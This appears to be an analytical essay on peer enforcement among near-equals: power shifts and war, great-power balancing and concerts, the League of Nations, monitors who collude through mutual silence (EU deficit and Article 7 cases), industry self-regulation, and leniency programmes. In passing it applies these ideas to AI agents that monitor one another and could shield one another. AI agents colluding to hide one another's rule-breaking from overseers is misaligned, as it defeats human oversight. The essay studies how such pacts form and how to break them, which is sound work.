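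The allies in these cases are defending their own share. A council that stops a dictator from robbing its members has no similar reason to stop him from robbing everyone else, and it may divide the proceeds with him. People outside the ruling group have to rely on protests or revolution, which Egorov and Sonin classify as external threats to the regime.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

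So far the stronger side has broken the bargain, but *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the side losing strength may break it first, because it expects the other side to demand better terms later.

Suppose two states divide an income of 1 each year. Either can start a war in which the winner takes everything from then on, but the war permanently destroys 20% of that income. One state, the rising state, has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance from next year on. With a discount factor of 0.95, an income of 1 every year is worth 20 today.

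If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning an income worth 16, so fighting is worth 11.2. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole income for this year. From next year, the rising state could get an average of 48% of the income by fighting, so it will accept no less. That leaves at most 52% for the declining state. Waiting is therefore worth at most 10.88, which is less than 11.2, so the declining state attacks.

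Both states would do better by agreeing to split the income 60–40 in the declining state's favour forever. The declining state would get 12 instead of 11.2, and the rising state would get 8 instead of 4.8. But the rising state can't be trusted to keep to this once it is strong enough to demand more. Powell calls this a commitment problem, and it arises even though both states know exactly what will happen.

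If the same 30-point shift takes longer, the rising state has more years in which it is weak enough to make large concessions.

| Time the shift takes | Most the declining state can get by waiting | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10.88 | 11.20 |
| Two years | 11.34 | 11.20 |
| Three years | 11.77 | 11.20 |

Stretching the shift over just two years is enough to keep the peace here. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides have to divide minus what each could secure alone. If c is the fraction that war destroys and both sides are very patient, a sudden shift leads to war when

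shift × (1 − c) > c.

If war destroys 20% of the income, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. If war destroys only 5%, a shift of just over 5 points is enough. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. Rapid growth in the strength of one member, whether a state or an AI agent, can therefore endanger an agreement that everyone has kept.

Patience, which helps players cooperate in the folk theorem, makes war more likely here because a patient state gives more weight to its future losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the declining state in the example would narrowly prefer to wait even if the whole shift came in one year. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shift would have to be spread over at least nine years to avoid war.

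Powell finds the same problem when striking first gives a state an advantage. A state that negotiates weakens its own position by giving its rival a chance to attack first. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, patient states can't settle when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

States also bargain over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, a state will give up territory bit by bit without fighting if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Powell shows that a state may fight over a mountain pass or river whose loss would suddenly make its rival much stronger.

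A government may also prefer war because winning would help it keep power at home. Suppose a ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles a dispute, and an 80% chance if it fights and wins. Whichever faction holds office gets 80% of the country's resources, and the other gets 20%. If the country has a 60% chance of winning a war that destroys 10% of the prize, the ruling faction will settle only for at least 73% of the prize. The other country will concede no more than 64%, so the two countries fight. If both factions could agree on how to share the gains from peace, they could find a settlement that everyone preferred to war.

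Keeping power equal can be expensive too. In another of Powell's models, states must keep buying weapons to deter an attack. If the states are very patient and the combined burden of arms is larger than the share of resources that war would destroy, at least one prefers war, even if attacking brings no military advantage. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

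Other members could in principle hold a member who is growing stronger to his promises, but only if they trust one another. Suppose Five's power is about to grow from 5 to 8. Three and Four can remove him now, but Four would then eliminate Three. If they wait, Five will eliminate them both. Three loses either way, so she has no reason to help Four. A fourth member with a power of 4.5 would make it safe for Three to act, because she, Four and the newcomer could remove Five and remain a stable group. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, though, the three would remove Five even if his power weren't growing.

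## How great powers have restrained one another, and when they failed to

Great powers have lived with shifts in strength for centuries without a government above them. They have tried to restrain one another in three ways, which people often confuse. Balancing means forming alliances or building up arms against a power that threatens to dominate. In a concert, the powers also agree on limits and consult one another before they act. Collective security is the most demanding, because every member must help punish any aggressor. Strang (2024) describes it in *Collective failure* as nations voluntarily uniting to defend a victim of aggression.

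Balancing, concerts and collective security differ in how powers respond when a strong state seizes a poor, remote province from a weak one. Powers that only balance will ignore the seizure unless it makes the strong state dangerous to them. Members of a concert will object that the state acted without their consent, though they may settle for a conference or a share of the gains. Members of a collective security system must act even if none of them cares who owns the province.

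Peers can enforce rules on one another only while no single one of them can defeat the rest, so it matters whether states reliably balance. Balancing alone is not quite peer enforcement, though, since its target may have broken no rule.

### Whether states balance

*Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, contains the best-known argument that great powers restrain one another. Waltz argued that states have no protector, so each has to ensure its own survival. When one grows threatening, the others arm or form alliances, and those that fail to do so suffer for it. Balances of power therefore keep forming, whether or not anyone wants them. Waltz later wrote that this had happened "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

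In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) object that nearly all the evidence came from modern Europe. With other specialists, they studied older and non-European systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, China before its unification, Rome, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They counted a group of states as a system if each had to take the others' behaviour into account, and called the system hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily.

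They also defined balancing strictly. An alliance counted only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A king who helped the Assyrians defeat a local rival was therefore bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side, even if the rival was the greater danger to him. Efforts at home, such as copying a powerful neighbour's army or administration, also counted as balancing.

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports that one state repeatedly came to dominate in cases spanning more than two thousand years, which contradicts the idea that state systems naturally tend towards balance. The result depends somewhat on where the boundaries of each system are drawn. Rome dominated the Mediterranean, for example, but never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. Even so, Parthia's survival did little for the Greek cities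 that had lost their independence to Rome.

Kaufman and his co-editors suggest several reasons why balancing fails. Each state would rather let others fight, and it may be unclear which neighbour is the real threat. Officials and landowners may block reforms that would strengthen the state at their expense. A rising power can also make separate offers to its opponents. According to the ancient Chinese historian Sima Qian, a minister of the state of Qin promised the king of Chu 600 li of land (a li was roughly 400 metres) if he broke with his ally Qi. The king did so, and the minister then said he had promised only six. Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

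The European evidence looks more favourable to Waltz. In a 2005 study, Jack Levy and William Thompson counted the alliances that great powers formed against the strongest land power between 1495 and 1999. They found a clear tendency to balance, mainly once that power held about a third or more of the great powers' military strength. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they found much less balancing against the leading sea power. As sea power became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers usually want access to markets rather than their rivals' territory.

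Europe also had outside help. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that new powers, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered the European system and restored its balance. A closed group of peers can't be rebalanced this way because no new powers can enter it.

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three systems of three powers, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in East Asia. It finds that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, much as the coalition models predict. But when one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race each other to prey on it.

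In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), the historian Paul Schroeder challenged the theory using the European history it draws on. He found that many governments hid from threats, staying neutral and hoping the danger would pass. Others joined the stronger side or tried to remove the threat through an agreement on common rules. The wars against Napoleon include all of these responses. Prussia stayed neutral for more than a decade before fighting him in 1806. Russia fought him and then became his ally in 1807. Austria lost to him several times, married an archduchess to him, and sent troops to help him invade Russia in 1812.

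Even a state that nobody is threatening may want to join the stronger side, because it may get a share of the winnings. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, notes that scholars have traditionally expected states to balance, while foreign policymakers have long expected them to bandwagon.

Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman defended neorealism, Waltz's approach, in a 1995 reply to Schroeder. Schroeder's categories can be hard to apply, for example to a defeated state that submits while rebuilding its army. Austria and Prussia both turned on Napoleon in 1813 and joined the coalition that defeated him. A defender of Waltz can also argue that his theory is about the outcome, whatever individual states did along the way.

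That defence works for Europe, where no state kept control of the continent for long, but it works badly for the ancient cases, which usually ended in domination. It also leaves unclear how long a balance may take to return before the theory counts as wrong. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books and concluded that together they give strong grounds for rejecting balance as the normal condition of international politics, though he thinks a weak version of the theory might survive. Peers therefore cannot assume their power will stay comparable just because they would all lose if one of them came to dominate.

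### Passing the buck and being dragged into war

Even states that agree on who the threat is may leave the fighting to others. This is called buck-passing, and it is a form of second-order free riding. An alliance can also fail in the opposite way, when members support one another so readily that a reckless one drags the rest into its war. Christensen and Snyder (1990) call this chain-ganging in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. They point out that Waltz's theory allows for either mistake when there are several great powers but cannot predict which one they will make.

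They argue that it depends on whether governments think attacking is easier than defending. To see why, suppose a state would lose 20 if its neighbour fell to an aggressor, and 6 if it joined the war at the start.

| What the state believes | Neighbour falls alone | Neighbour falls with help | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking is easy | 70% | 30% | 8 | Join at once |
| Defending is easy | 20% | 10% | 2 | Wait |

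In 1914, most European governments expected a short war that an attacker could win. France feared that Germany would overrun it unless Russia helped quickly, so it became less willing to restrain Russia. In 1912, when Austria mobilised part of its army during a war in the Balkans, the French war minister had even complained to a Russian attaché that Russia had responded too weakly.

Russia's behaviour is good evidence for this account. As late as 1910, its General Staff expected Germany to direct its main attack at Russia, yet Russian officers resisted a closer commitment to France. After about 1911, they expected Germany to attack France first, and they tightened the alliance because they now feared that France would fall quickly and leave Russia to face Germany alone. If states simply allied when they expected to be the next target, Russia would have done the reverse. In August 1914, Russia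 invaded East Prussia before its army was ready, and the Germans encircled and destroyed a force of about 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

Britain could safely wait because the Channel protected it. It sent only a small army at first and relied on French and Russian soldiers until 1916, when both allies seemed close to exhaustion.

By the 1930s, the experience of trench warfare had convinced most governments that defence was stronger than attack. Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time, and said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not take risks for other countries' benefit. When France collapsed the next year, according to Khrushchev's memoirs, he asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Hitler had meanwhile been able to fight his opponents one at a time. By seizing Czechoslovakia, he also gained its army's equipment and one of Europe's largest arms manufacturers.

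Governments had misjudged the technology both times. Machine guns and trenches favoured the defender in 1914, and tanks favoured the attacker by 1940. Christensen and Snyder chose two wars that Waltz had already used to illustrate the two mistakes, so their explanation fits these cases partly by design. They also consider other explanations, such as ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union, but the French republic had earlier formed a close alliance with the tsar.

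A pact to punish every attack therefore does not remove the problem. If members can decide case by case, each may wait for the others to act. If they promise support whatever happens, they lose their main way to restrain an ally who is about to start a war.

### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon, the great powers did more than balance against one another. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed in 1815 to meet regularly, and admitted France three years later. In his 1985 essay *From Balance to Concert*, Jervis dates the Concert of Europe from 1815 to 1854, though it was strongest only until 1822. Its members often declined to exploit one another's temporary weakness, because each expected the others to show the same restraint.

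The great powers could see much of what the others were doing. Besides meeting, governments often told one another their plans in advance, even when they expected objections. A state that did this gave up surprise, but it learned how the others would respond while it could still change its plans. The powers also negotiated jointly with third parties, particularly the Ottoman Empire. This put more pressure on the Ottomans and let each power check that no other was making a private deal.

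The great powers' rules mostly concerned acts that others could recognise. A power was not supposed to change Europe's borders without the others' consent. When Britain, France and Russia intervened to secure Greek independence, they promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights for themselves. The five powers made a similar promise about Belgium. They also largely gave up stirring up revolts in one another's countries, which had been a common way to weaken a rival.

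Each power risked a great deal if cooperation failed. The wars had been long and ruinous, France might threaten Europe again, and many rulers believed that war led to revolution. Jervis describes their incentives as a prisoner's dilemma in which exploiting the others is only slightly better than cooperating, and open rivalry is much worse. The payoffs in Ostrom's meadow follow the same pattern, which is why restraint there takes hardly any patience. In a more ordinary rivalry, mutual restraint might yield 10, cheating 18 and mutual competition 6. A cheat would gain 8 at once and lose only 4 in each later round, so restraint would require a discount factor of at least 2/3, compared with 1/11 in the meadow.

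Cooperating was also less dangerous than usual. If one power exploited another, the victim could expect the rest to help, or at least not to join in. Jervis thinks the lack of other strong powers may be one reason cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union broke down so soon after 1945.

He argues that concerts form only after a large war against a state that tried to dominate. He counts three, and the two that followed the world wars lasted about a year each, so his theory rests heavily on one lasting success. He also has to explain the failure after 1919 partly by American and Russian domestic politics, which his theory does not cover.

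The conditions that support a concert also fade. People forget the war, and those who never fought in it come to power. Each government remembers its own sacrifices better than those of others. A strong common interest in cooperation can even encourage a state to cheat, if it concludes that its partners will tolerate the cheating. In the 1840s, the French prime minister thought that pursuing French influence in Spain would cause only a brief coolness with Britain, but the quarrel badly damaged relations between the two countries.

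To liberals in Naples and Madrid, the great powers' cooperation in the Concert looked much like collusion. Austria put down a revolution in Naples in 1821 with Russian and Prussian approval, and France restored the Spanish king's absolute rule in 1823. Britain opposed using the Concert to justify such interventions because it suspected the other powers of pursuing narrow interests.

The Crimean War ended the Concert of Europe. In July 1853, Russia occupied two Ottoman principalities on the Danube to enforce its claim to protect Orthodox Christians in the empire. Diplomats from the other four powers drafted a compromise in Vienna, which Russia accepted. The Ottomans demanded changes, and a leaked Russian document then showed that Russia read the text as confirming its claim. Britain and France dropped the compromise and went to war with Russia in March 1854. The tsar had counted on Austria's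 support because his troops had helped it crush a Hungarian revolt in 1849, but Austria demanded that he withdraw from the principalities. The powers could all see the occupation, but they could not agree on what Russia was entitled to, and Russia misjudged how they would respond.

### The League of Nations and Abyssinia

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, made collective security a legal duty. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was to be treated as having attacked all the others, who had to cut off trade with it. On 3 October 1935, Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, which was also a member. The League easily detected the breach, and about fifty governments agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant.

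The League also acted quickly, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*, imposing sanctions on 11 October that banned loans and some trade but left out oil, coal and iron. Mussolini blamed the sanctions for hardship at home and used them to rally support for the war. Italian troops entered the Abyssinian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July.

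Several countries that could have hurt Italy held back. The United States, the world's largest oil producer, had never joined the League, and Germany had left. Austria and Hungary were members but refused to join its sanctions. Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships, and France resisted an oil embargo.

Whether a League of Nations embargo on Italy would have worked depended largely on countries outside the League. *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006) uses Italian industrial data to estimate the effect of sanctions the League did not impose. Italian industry could have survived without coal from League members as long as Germany kept supplying it. Italy was vulnerable to an oil embargo that included the heavy residues left over from refining. But an earlier version of the study, *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, concludes that the effect depended entirely on the American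 attitude and that the League would have failed alone. Oil sellers in League countries would have lost their Italian customers to American competitors.

This gave the League a respectable reason to hesitate, but Britain and France had other reasons too. Mussolini hinted that an oil embargo would mean war, and neither government wanted to fight him. They also wanted his help against Hitler. RGS History's *The Abyssinian Crisis, 1934-36* recounts that Mussolini had moved troops to the Austrian border in 1934, after Austrian Nazis murdered the chancellor. In April 1935, Italy had joined Britain and France in opposing further German breaches of the peace treaties.

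A rough calculation shows how this could discourage enforcement. If upholding the Covenant in Abyssinia is worth 3 to France and keeping Italy as a partner is worth 20, a one in five chance of driving Italy towards Germany is an expected loss of 4. That is enough to stop France from acting, although it has no doubt that Italy is guilty.

In December 1935, the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini a large part of Abyssinia in return for peace. Newspapers published the plan, and public anger forced Hoare to resign. Mussolini, alarmed by the prospect of oil sanctions, also began seeking closer ties with Hitler that month. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the peace treaties had demilitarised, and France became even less willing to confront Italy. Two years later, Mussolini accepted Germany's annexation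 of Austria.

Britain and France had punished Italy enough to offend it but not enough to stop it. It's hard to say whether they would have done better by enforcing the rule properly. An oil embargo might have pushed Mussolini to Hitler sooner, or failed because American companies kept selling Italy oil. But a League that had stopped Italy might have been worth far more than 3 to France when Hitler became the next aggressor.

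Haiti's delegate made a version of this argument when he warned the other members that each of them might one day be somebody's Ethiopia. Small states had reason to agree, because a rule that protected Abyssinia also protected them, but they had little power to enforce it. Britain and France had the power, but they saw Abyssinia as an outsider even though it was legally a member.

### The partitions of Poland

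A balance of power can work against weak states. In the early 1770s, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared Russia would become too strong. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia, Austria and Prussia would each take land from Poland. In 1772 they took almost a third of its territory and avoided a war with one another.

Kaufman and colleagues note that great powers can keep their relative positions by each taking the same amount from a neighbour. Diplomats called this compensation. If three powers have a strength of 10 each and one of them takes 3 from a neighbour, the other two face a stronger rival. If each takes 1, the neighbour still loses 3, but all three powers have 11 and none has gained on the others.

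In 1791 Poland tried to strengthen itself with a new constitution. It ended the long-standing right of any single member of parliament to block legislation, which had suited Poland's neighbours. Some Polish nobles who opposed the reforms asked Russia for help, and Russia invaded. Prussia had promised in 1790 to defend Poland, but it refused to do so and in 1793 joined Russia in taking more land. In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left. The European balance of power survived, but Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

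In the 1830s, the great powers guaranteed Belgium's independence, partly because none of them wanted a rival to control it. Britain in particular did not want a hostile power on the coast opposite its own, and it declared war on Germany when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914.

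## Peers who shield one another from enforcement

Peers who are meant to check one another can strike a bargain at outsiders' expense just by keeping quiet about what the others do. This is much easier than negotiating treaties, as Russia, Austria and Prussia had to do to divide Poland. In this arrangement, called mutual leniency, peers spare one another because each expects to need the same treatment later.

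### What silence is worth

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of a monitor who takes payment to keep quiet. An owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether his job is easy or hard, but the owner does not, so a worker with an easy job can call it hard and collect extra pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, which he can hide but cannot fake.

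Suppose the lie is worth 10 to the worker, so he will pay up to 10 for silence. He has to pay in favours or hide the money from the owner, so the supervisor gets only 60% of the value. The supervisor will therefore hide the proof unless the owner pays him at least 6 to reveal it. The owner can also reduce the extra pay for hard jobs. If the lie is then worth only 5, a reward of 3 is enough, but a worker whose job really is hard has less reason to do it well. Tirole shows that the owner loses nothing by considering only contracts under which no bribe is worth paying.

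The worker might instead pay the supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and finds that the owner can ignore it if checking is cheap and likely to turn something up. Presumably the supervisor then expects to earn too much from his reports to give up looking.

A group of equals has no owner to pay for reports. A member who reports a peer gets only his own share of any benefit from the rule, whereas if he stays silent, the peer can keep silent about him in return. Suppose two members each gain 2 a round by breaking a rule that protects only outsiders, and that if either reports the other, both will have to obey from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, each member's future gains are worth 18 today, so an outsider would have to offer more than 18 for a report. If the two will probably part soon, and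 the discount factor is only 0.5, the outsider would have to offer only slightly more than 2.

The conditions that help peers enforce their own rules also help them combine against outsiders. Frequent contact gives members more to lose by falling out, and members who can easily observe one another know at once who talked to outsiders. A small group is also more likely to stay silent. If each member independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, a pact of two survives about 90% of the time and a pact of ten about 60%.

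Peers gain much less from mutual leniency when breaking the rule hurts them. In Ostrom's meadow, two herders who overlooked each other's extra cattle would both end up with nothing. But a small pact within a larger group can still benefit its members. Suppose a member of a group of fifteen gains 2 by breaking the rule, and each of the others loses 0.5. If two members shield each other, each gains a net 1.5 and the remaining thirteen lose 1 each. If all fifteen joined in, each would lose a net 5.

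### Two governments over the deficit limit

In 2003, twelve of the European Union's fifteen members used the euro and had agreed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP. Heavy borrowing by one government could push up interest rates for the rest. The European Commission, the EU's executive, watched for breaches, but the members' own finance ministers decided what to do about them.

By November 2003, both France and Germany were over the deficit limit. Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France* reports that the Commission asked the ministers to threaten both countries with penalties unless they cut their deficits by at least 0.8% of GDP in 2004 and brought them below 3% by 2005. On 25 November, according to the European Court of Justice, the ministers' vote did not reach the required majority. They then agreed to put both procedures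 on hold.

France and Germany could not vote on their own notices, but each could vote on the other's. A notice needed two-thirds of the weighted votes of the other euro countries, which meant 40 out of 60. Germany, France and Italy had 10 votes each, so France or Germany could block the notice to the other with the help of Italy and one small country. Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland wanted to go ahead, but they had only 20 votes in total.

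The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, issued the same day, warned of "serious dangers". The Commission took the ministers to court, and in July 2004 the judges annulled the decision to suspend the procedures but did not order the ministers to punish anyone. Daniel Gros, who ran a Brussels think tank, told the American broadcaster VOA that the ministers still made the final decision on fines.

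The vote is consistent with a pact between two offenders, but it doesn't prove there was one. Some ministers may have thought it foolish to cut spending in a weak economy. Even Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, had called the deficit rules "stupid" a year earlier.

In 2011 the EU reversed its voting rule on penalties. A fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. With the votes of 2003 and a two-thirds threshold, an accused government would have needed allies with 40 of the 60 votes to stop a fine, instead of just over 20. A minister who abstains to avoid taking sides now helps enforcement.

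This makes a pact among a few governments much harder to sustain, but it doesn't help if the Commission itself is lenient. In 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, and the Commission then recommended fines of zero. That same year, a reporter asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why France had received so much leeway, and he said it was because it was France.

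### One friend with a veto

Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, governments can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently violates the Union's basic values, such as the independence of courts. All the other governments must first agree that the violation exists, so a single ally can block the suspension.

The Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017. The European Parliament opened one against Hungary in 2018 over concerns about judicial independence, corruption, media freedom and fundamental rights (tportal, *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske*, 2026). Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had already promised to protect Poland, and the Polish government promised to do the same for him. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele had suggested in 2016 that the EU proceed against both countries together, so that neither could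 protect the other. The EU never tried this, and neither case reached a vote.

Unanimity would have been hard to reach even without the pact. If each of 26 governments independently had a 95% chance of voting against Hungary, all of them would do so only about 26% of the time.

Poland could not shield Hungary when a decision needed only a qualified majority. In December 2022, the member governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funds under a separate regulation that protects the Union's budget. The other governments also had a more direct interest in protecting the budget, which they pay into, than in protecting the independence of Hungary's courts, because Hungarians lose most when that independence is lost.

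Voters, not other governments, removed the leaders at issue in both cases. The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024, after a change of government, and Péter Magyar replaced Orbán in 2026. That September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were on course to end the Hungarian case and that a final decision was expected in early 2027.

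The Article 7 case against Hungary was still open in December 2026. Before a debate in Parliament on 24 November, the centre-right EPP Group published *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, which argued that Hungary was no longer breaching EU values. Magyar's party belongs to this group, as Orbán's did until 2021. Karóczkai and Dózsa (2026) report in *Az Európai Parlamentben szólalkoztak össze a tiszás és a fideszes képviselők* that the two parties' members clashed in the debate. The Socialists want more reforms first, and Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) describes how the question of whether Hungary now obeys the rules has become part of the bargaining over Parliament's mid-term reshuffle.

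### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in a decade. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

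King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used reports that some 3,600 American chemical plants filed with the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business.

Members were dirtier than other firms to begin with, and they then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so they advise caution about saying that the programme did harm. That comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are more confident that members did not improve faster than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions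 by nearly half, so members were improving too, but no faster than before the programme began.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) re-examined this question using data on 3,278 plants and a method that accounts for firms choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) treat its findings and those of King and Lenox as evidence that such programmes can be counter-productive, though they also cite studies that found voluntary programmes effective.

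King and Lenox think the trouble may lie in what the members shared. Fishers who overfish run out of fish, but chemical firms that pollute lose little unless the public notices, and a trade association can try to influence what the public notices instead of reducing the pollution. Membership could even conceal careless firms by making them look like careful ones.

American nuclear operators were in a different position. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects members' plants with teams that include staff from other utilities. Rees describes its success in detail in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The operators were hostages because another accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also attributes their support for INPO to this shared risk. Devanney,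 a blogger scornful of the NRC, cites in addition a liability law that made the plants one another's insurers.

The operators had little reason to be lenient with one another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a utility can save $1 million a year by cutting corners, but doing so adds a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident that would cost every other utility $2 billion. Each of the others then faces an expected loss of $2 million a year. If two utilities overlooked each other's shortcuts, each would save $1 million a year but lose an expected $2 million. A chemical firm that emits a little too much does far less harm to other firms.

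INPO also had sanctions. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, it takes complaints to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives. Its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Some members challenged it in its first five years, but it emerged from a review by senior executives with more authority.

INPO had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Cooperation was also easier than in most industries. Ellis, a former head of INPO, notes that utilities served separate regions, ran nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect from one another.

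With so many differences, nobody can say how much of INPO's record is due to the operators' shared risk and how much to the regulator. Outsiders also can't check INPO's inspections, because it keeps the reports confidential. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

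The arrangement may now be weakening. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chair defends this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Membership of INPO is voluntary, and only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. If the NRC relies on INPO while INPO relies on the threat of NRC action, cuts at either could weaken both.

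Responsible Care moved closer to the nuclear model in 2005, when it began requiring every member to obtain independent certification, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes rely on pressure from regulators or campaigners to discipline members, and often on third parties to check them.

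### How outsiders break a pact

Outsiders can also try to make silence less attractive. Competition authorities have the most experience with this. Since 1993, the United States Department of Justice has given full immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, if it meets certain conditions. Some researchers hope to use such methods on AI agents that check one another.

Suppose two firms each expect another 5 in profit from their cartel, and each face a fine of 20 if the authorities convict them. If neither confesses, the authorities still have a 10% chance of finding the cartel. If both confess, each has an even chance of being the first to do so. The table shows one firm's expected payoff.

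| The firm's choice | Rival stays silent | Rival confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | +3 | −20 |
| Confess, no leniency | −20 | −20 |
| Confess, immunity for the first | 0 | −10 |

A firm never gains by confessing unless leniency is available, in which case it should confess as soon as it sees more than a 23% chance that its rival will. The cartel can survive if the firms trust each other completely, but modest suspicion is enough to start a race to confess. In the vitamins cartel of the 1990s, the French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed first and escaped criminal fines. In 1999, its partner Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million, and another partner, BASF, agreed to pay $225 million.

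The economist Nathan Miller estimated the programme's effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using all the cartel cases the department brought over twenty years. He concluded that leniency raised the rate at which the authorities detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which firms formed them by 59%. Nobody can count the cartels that escape detection, so he inferred both figures from the pattern of discoveries, which rose after the reform and later fell below their pre-reform level. This would be expected if the authorities first caught more cartels and firms then formed fewer, but other changes in enforcement during the 1990s could account for part of the pattern.

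Leniency can also help a cartel, because members can threaten to confess if somebody undercuts the agreed price. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which leniency deterred people from forming cartels but made the surviving cartels more stable. When the experimenters also paid a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

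Rewards also work outside the laboratory. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, and these rewards matter most in health care. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) that employees exposed 41% of the large corporate frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

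A reward has to be larger than the value of silence but smaller than the fine. The two members' pact is worth 18 to each of them. If a report earned 25 and the fine were only 20, they could take turns breaking the rule and reporting each other, and make 5 between them each time. Large rewards also tempt people to make false accusations, so somebody has to check the evidence.

Outsiders can instead rotate the monitors, so that a monitor who keeps quiet is less likely to have the favour returned. If five peers take turns checking one another and each pair meets only every fourth round, a pact between two of them is worth about 3.8 instead of 18. But if all five tell one another who kept quiet, any of them can return the favour, and rotation achieves little. Rotation also wastes what a monitor has learned about the person he watches. The economist Klaus Abbink found in a 2004 experiment that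 rotating officials reduced bribes significantly, but the players in that experiment were strangers.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a broader reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would do alone.

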